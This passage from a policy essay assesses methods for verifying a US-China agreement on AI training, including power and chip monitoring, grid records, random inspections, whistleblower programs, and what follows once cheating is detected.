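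They then tried eight ways of disguising training. The best one hid it in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs over a whole day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. The results are good, but they come from a model of a data centre, not a real one. Other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

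Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, inspectors who tested 500 sites every day would get about 180 false alarms a year. Requiring alarms on two consecutive days would remove nearly all of these if errors on different days were independent, and a run that lasted months would still give inspectors many chances to catch it.

Sensors closer to the chip give more detail but have their own weaknesses. Kimpson and colleagues cite one study in which the chip's counters identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised workloads. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a monitor flagged all undisguised training in a development test. But it learns what to ignore from examples of permitted work, and if a little training gets into those examples, it can stop flagging training without any sign of a fault. In an international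 inspection, the host would probably supply the examples.

Another approach is to make forbidden training impractical. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions need to send out only text. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code. The method would become less effective if developers found ways to train models with less communication between chips.

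Chips that kept signed logs of everything they ran could provide the most complete record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates this option as the most transparent but finds severe security problems with it, partly because a government may not trust the supplier. For example, Beijing would have to trust logs from chips designed by an American company. A separate device beside each chip would avoid some of that difficulty, since both sides could examine it first. One version could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years.

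### Clusters nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden clusters would be the first part of any agreement to fail as the threshold fell. The 10-megawatt limit for satellites is based on the results of one program, which missed all four smaller data centres in its sample. The largest of the four used 3.2 megawatts.

Electricity records can help detect smaller clusters. A cluster of 16 H100s, with cooling, draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, roughly as much as 20 American homes, and few businesses use power so steadily. Utilities already look for patterns like this. In British Columbia, a power company that compared readings from thousands of meters cut electricity theft, mostly by cannabis growers, by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each grower used about as much power as a 16-chip cluster.

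A violator could hide clusters at the sites of larger power users, which inspectors would then have to visit. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites large enough to conceal a cluster and calculates how many random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years. For comparison, American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

| Size of secret run | Hidden 16-chip clusters needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year in Parshall's worst case |
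|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | about 24,000 | about 40,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | about 2,600 | about 6,700 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | about 270 | about 800 |

Larger training runs are easier to catch because they must be hidden at more sites. By the same calculation, a run of 10^24 FLOP would need only one or two clusters, and inspectors would have to visit around 100,000 sites a year to catch it. Random visits can therefore support a high threshold but not one as low as MIRI's.

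Limiting the memory of unregistered clusters would hinder the largest training runs. Parshall estimates that it would raise the number of 16-chip clusters needed for a 10^27 FLOP run from about 1,300 to about 34,000, because a small cluster could then train only a small model and would need far more computation to compensate. For a 10^26 FLOP run, the number would rise only from 131 to about 300.

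These estimates assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the cluster and, more importantly, that the meter readings are accurate. Trusting the meters is reasonable when a government is looking for a company that breaks its rules. But in the reference agreement, the government may be the one cheating, and it could alter the utility's records or supply the power itself. A rival would then need its own sensors or inspectors.

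### People who might talk

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on technology. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

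Governments could improve the odds considerably. Scher points to the American program that pays people who report securities fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and void any contract that forbade them to speak. Asylum for families is particularly useful in countries where relatives might suffer for what a whistleblower said. Scher also suggests resident auditors, like the inspectors American regulators have kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

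The Soviet bioweapons program's roughly 65,000 staff put in about a million person-years of work before the first senior defector came forward. At that rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would probably never produce a senior defector. The comparison is too pessimistic, since most Soviet employees did not know what the work was for and few could travel, whereas an AI developer's engineers would understand what they were training. Still, a government that wanted to cheat would choose loyal people and watch them, so rewards and escape routes for defectors probably matter more than the size of the staff.

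### How ready the methods are

In the table, "deployed" means people already use the method for this or a closely similar purpose, and "prototyped" means researchers have tested it on hardware or in simulation. The last column gives the nearest counterpart in biological weapons.

| Method | Readiness | Bioweapons counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with inspections | Proposed | Comparing growth-media purchases with hospital use |
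| Location reports from chips | Proposed | Cameras watching equipment at Al Hakam |
| Customer checks on rented chips | Proposed for a treaty | Export licences for large fermenters |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Prototyped | Taking samples from a production line |
| Power meters at data centres | Prototyped, in simulation | Judging a plant's purpose from its air filters |
| Network limits | Proposed | No close counterpart |
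| Signed logs from chips | Security features deployed, treaty use proposed | A plant's own production records |
| Satellite images | Deployed | Photographs of Vozrozhdeniye Island |
| Grid records and random visits | Deployed against power theft, proposed for AI | Random visits in the 2001 draft protocol |
| Resident inspectors | Deployed at nuclear plants | UNSCOM's teams in Iraq |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Deployed in finance and chemical inspections | Pasechnik and Alibek |

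Engineers have started building some of the missing verification equipment. The hardware firm Amodo is setting up a pilot that records the traffic between chips and re-runs their work on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing runs racks of H100 servers as a test bed, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its failures and successes. Both firms hope to supply such systems, but the right way to find out whether they work is to give an opponent control over the test plan. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A is one to two years away. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, which is little compared with what a state might spend on cheating.

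Each side also has to trust the other's instruments. China would see a meter or chip that only American engineers had examined as a possible spying device, and vice versa. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, recommends research on checking methods that both countries can trust. It divides the methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and says that they vary in maturity and need more testing.

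Cryptography might reduce how much an inspection reveals. An article in Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct, without showing the data. Washington could learn that a run had stayed below the threshold without learning anything about the model. But such a proof covers only the data the owner supplies. Iraq could have proved that its declarations were consistent while omitting Al Hakam's real purpose. Such a proof also would not stop a rival from combining permitted answers with other sources to draw the wider inferences Daley warns about.

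### What follows detection

Fred Iklé's question about what comes after detection is harder to answer for AI, because the violator may gain its advantage within months. Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". The parties would therefore have to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what happens next.

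*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) applies lessons from international efforts against money laundering. Since verification will never be perfect, Wagman wants the consequences of cheating to be serious enough to deter it. Wagman also wants the two governments to agree beforehand which warning signs would oblige both to slow down, such as a sharp rise in how much AI research AI does by itself. That would leave less to argue about in a crisis, although the governments could still dispute whether a sign had appeared.

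The mildest response is to talk. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a standing channel with technical officials and industry representatives, which would include consultation and review after an incident. The channel would adapt existing military links, such as the defence telephone line between the two countries. Like the incident hotline, it could clear up a misunderstanding, but it is not a penalty and works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

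An inspection on demand could settle some suspicions. Under MIRI's online draft, an international council could order one by majority vote, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year, while Parshall's random searches require hundreds or thousands of visits, so inspectors would need a good lead before using one. It would be hard to remove a large cluster within 24 hours, but not a small one.

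Governments may also hesitate to order inspections. The chemical weapons treaty allows short-notice inspections of any site, but Scher notes that no member has ever asked for one. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council begins with only two members, the United States and China. Unless either could order an inspection alone, the accused country could block it, as a permanent member of the Security Council can block an investigation under the Biological Weapons Convention.

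Economic pressure would hurt a violator more. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Advanced chips are the obvious target because so few firms make them. The same threat could later discourage cheating, provided that the United States lifted the restrictions while China complied. If China expected the restrictions to continue regardless, the threat would give it no reason to comply.

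Chip restrictions have other weaknesses. They slow the purchase of new chips but leave a violator with those it already owns, which may be enough to finish the training run. Long use would also encourage China to build its own supply chain, making a chip register harder to compile because foreign suppliers' records are the best basis for one. China could not threaten the United States in the same way, because it does not supply it with advanced AI chips, and would have to retaliate with something else. Daley suggests graduated measures that either side could apply, beginning with closer inspection and then suspending access to each other's markets. These are more believable threats than an all-out trade war, but a government that expected a decisive advantage from a violation might accept the penalties.

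MIRI's draft agreement allows members to use force after sanctions and other measures, or at once in an emergency. They could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its data centres, even in a country that had never joined. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence and the belief that superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a related form of deterrence outside any treaty, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage the AI projects of any state that seeks sole dominance.

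AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that such a threat works only if states can see how far a rival has progressed. A government that sees too little will strike too late or at the wrong target. The American case for invading Iraq, for example, relied on mobile germ laboratories that did not exist. A threat to bomb data centres in China or the United States is hard to believe, because both countries have nuclear weapons. The threat would also give each country a reason to hide or bury its computers, making the other checks less reliable. If someone had already copied the finished model elsewhere, an attack would destroy the chips but not the model.
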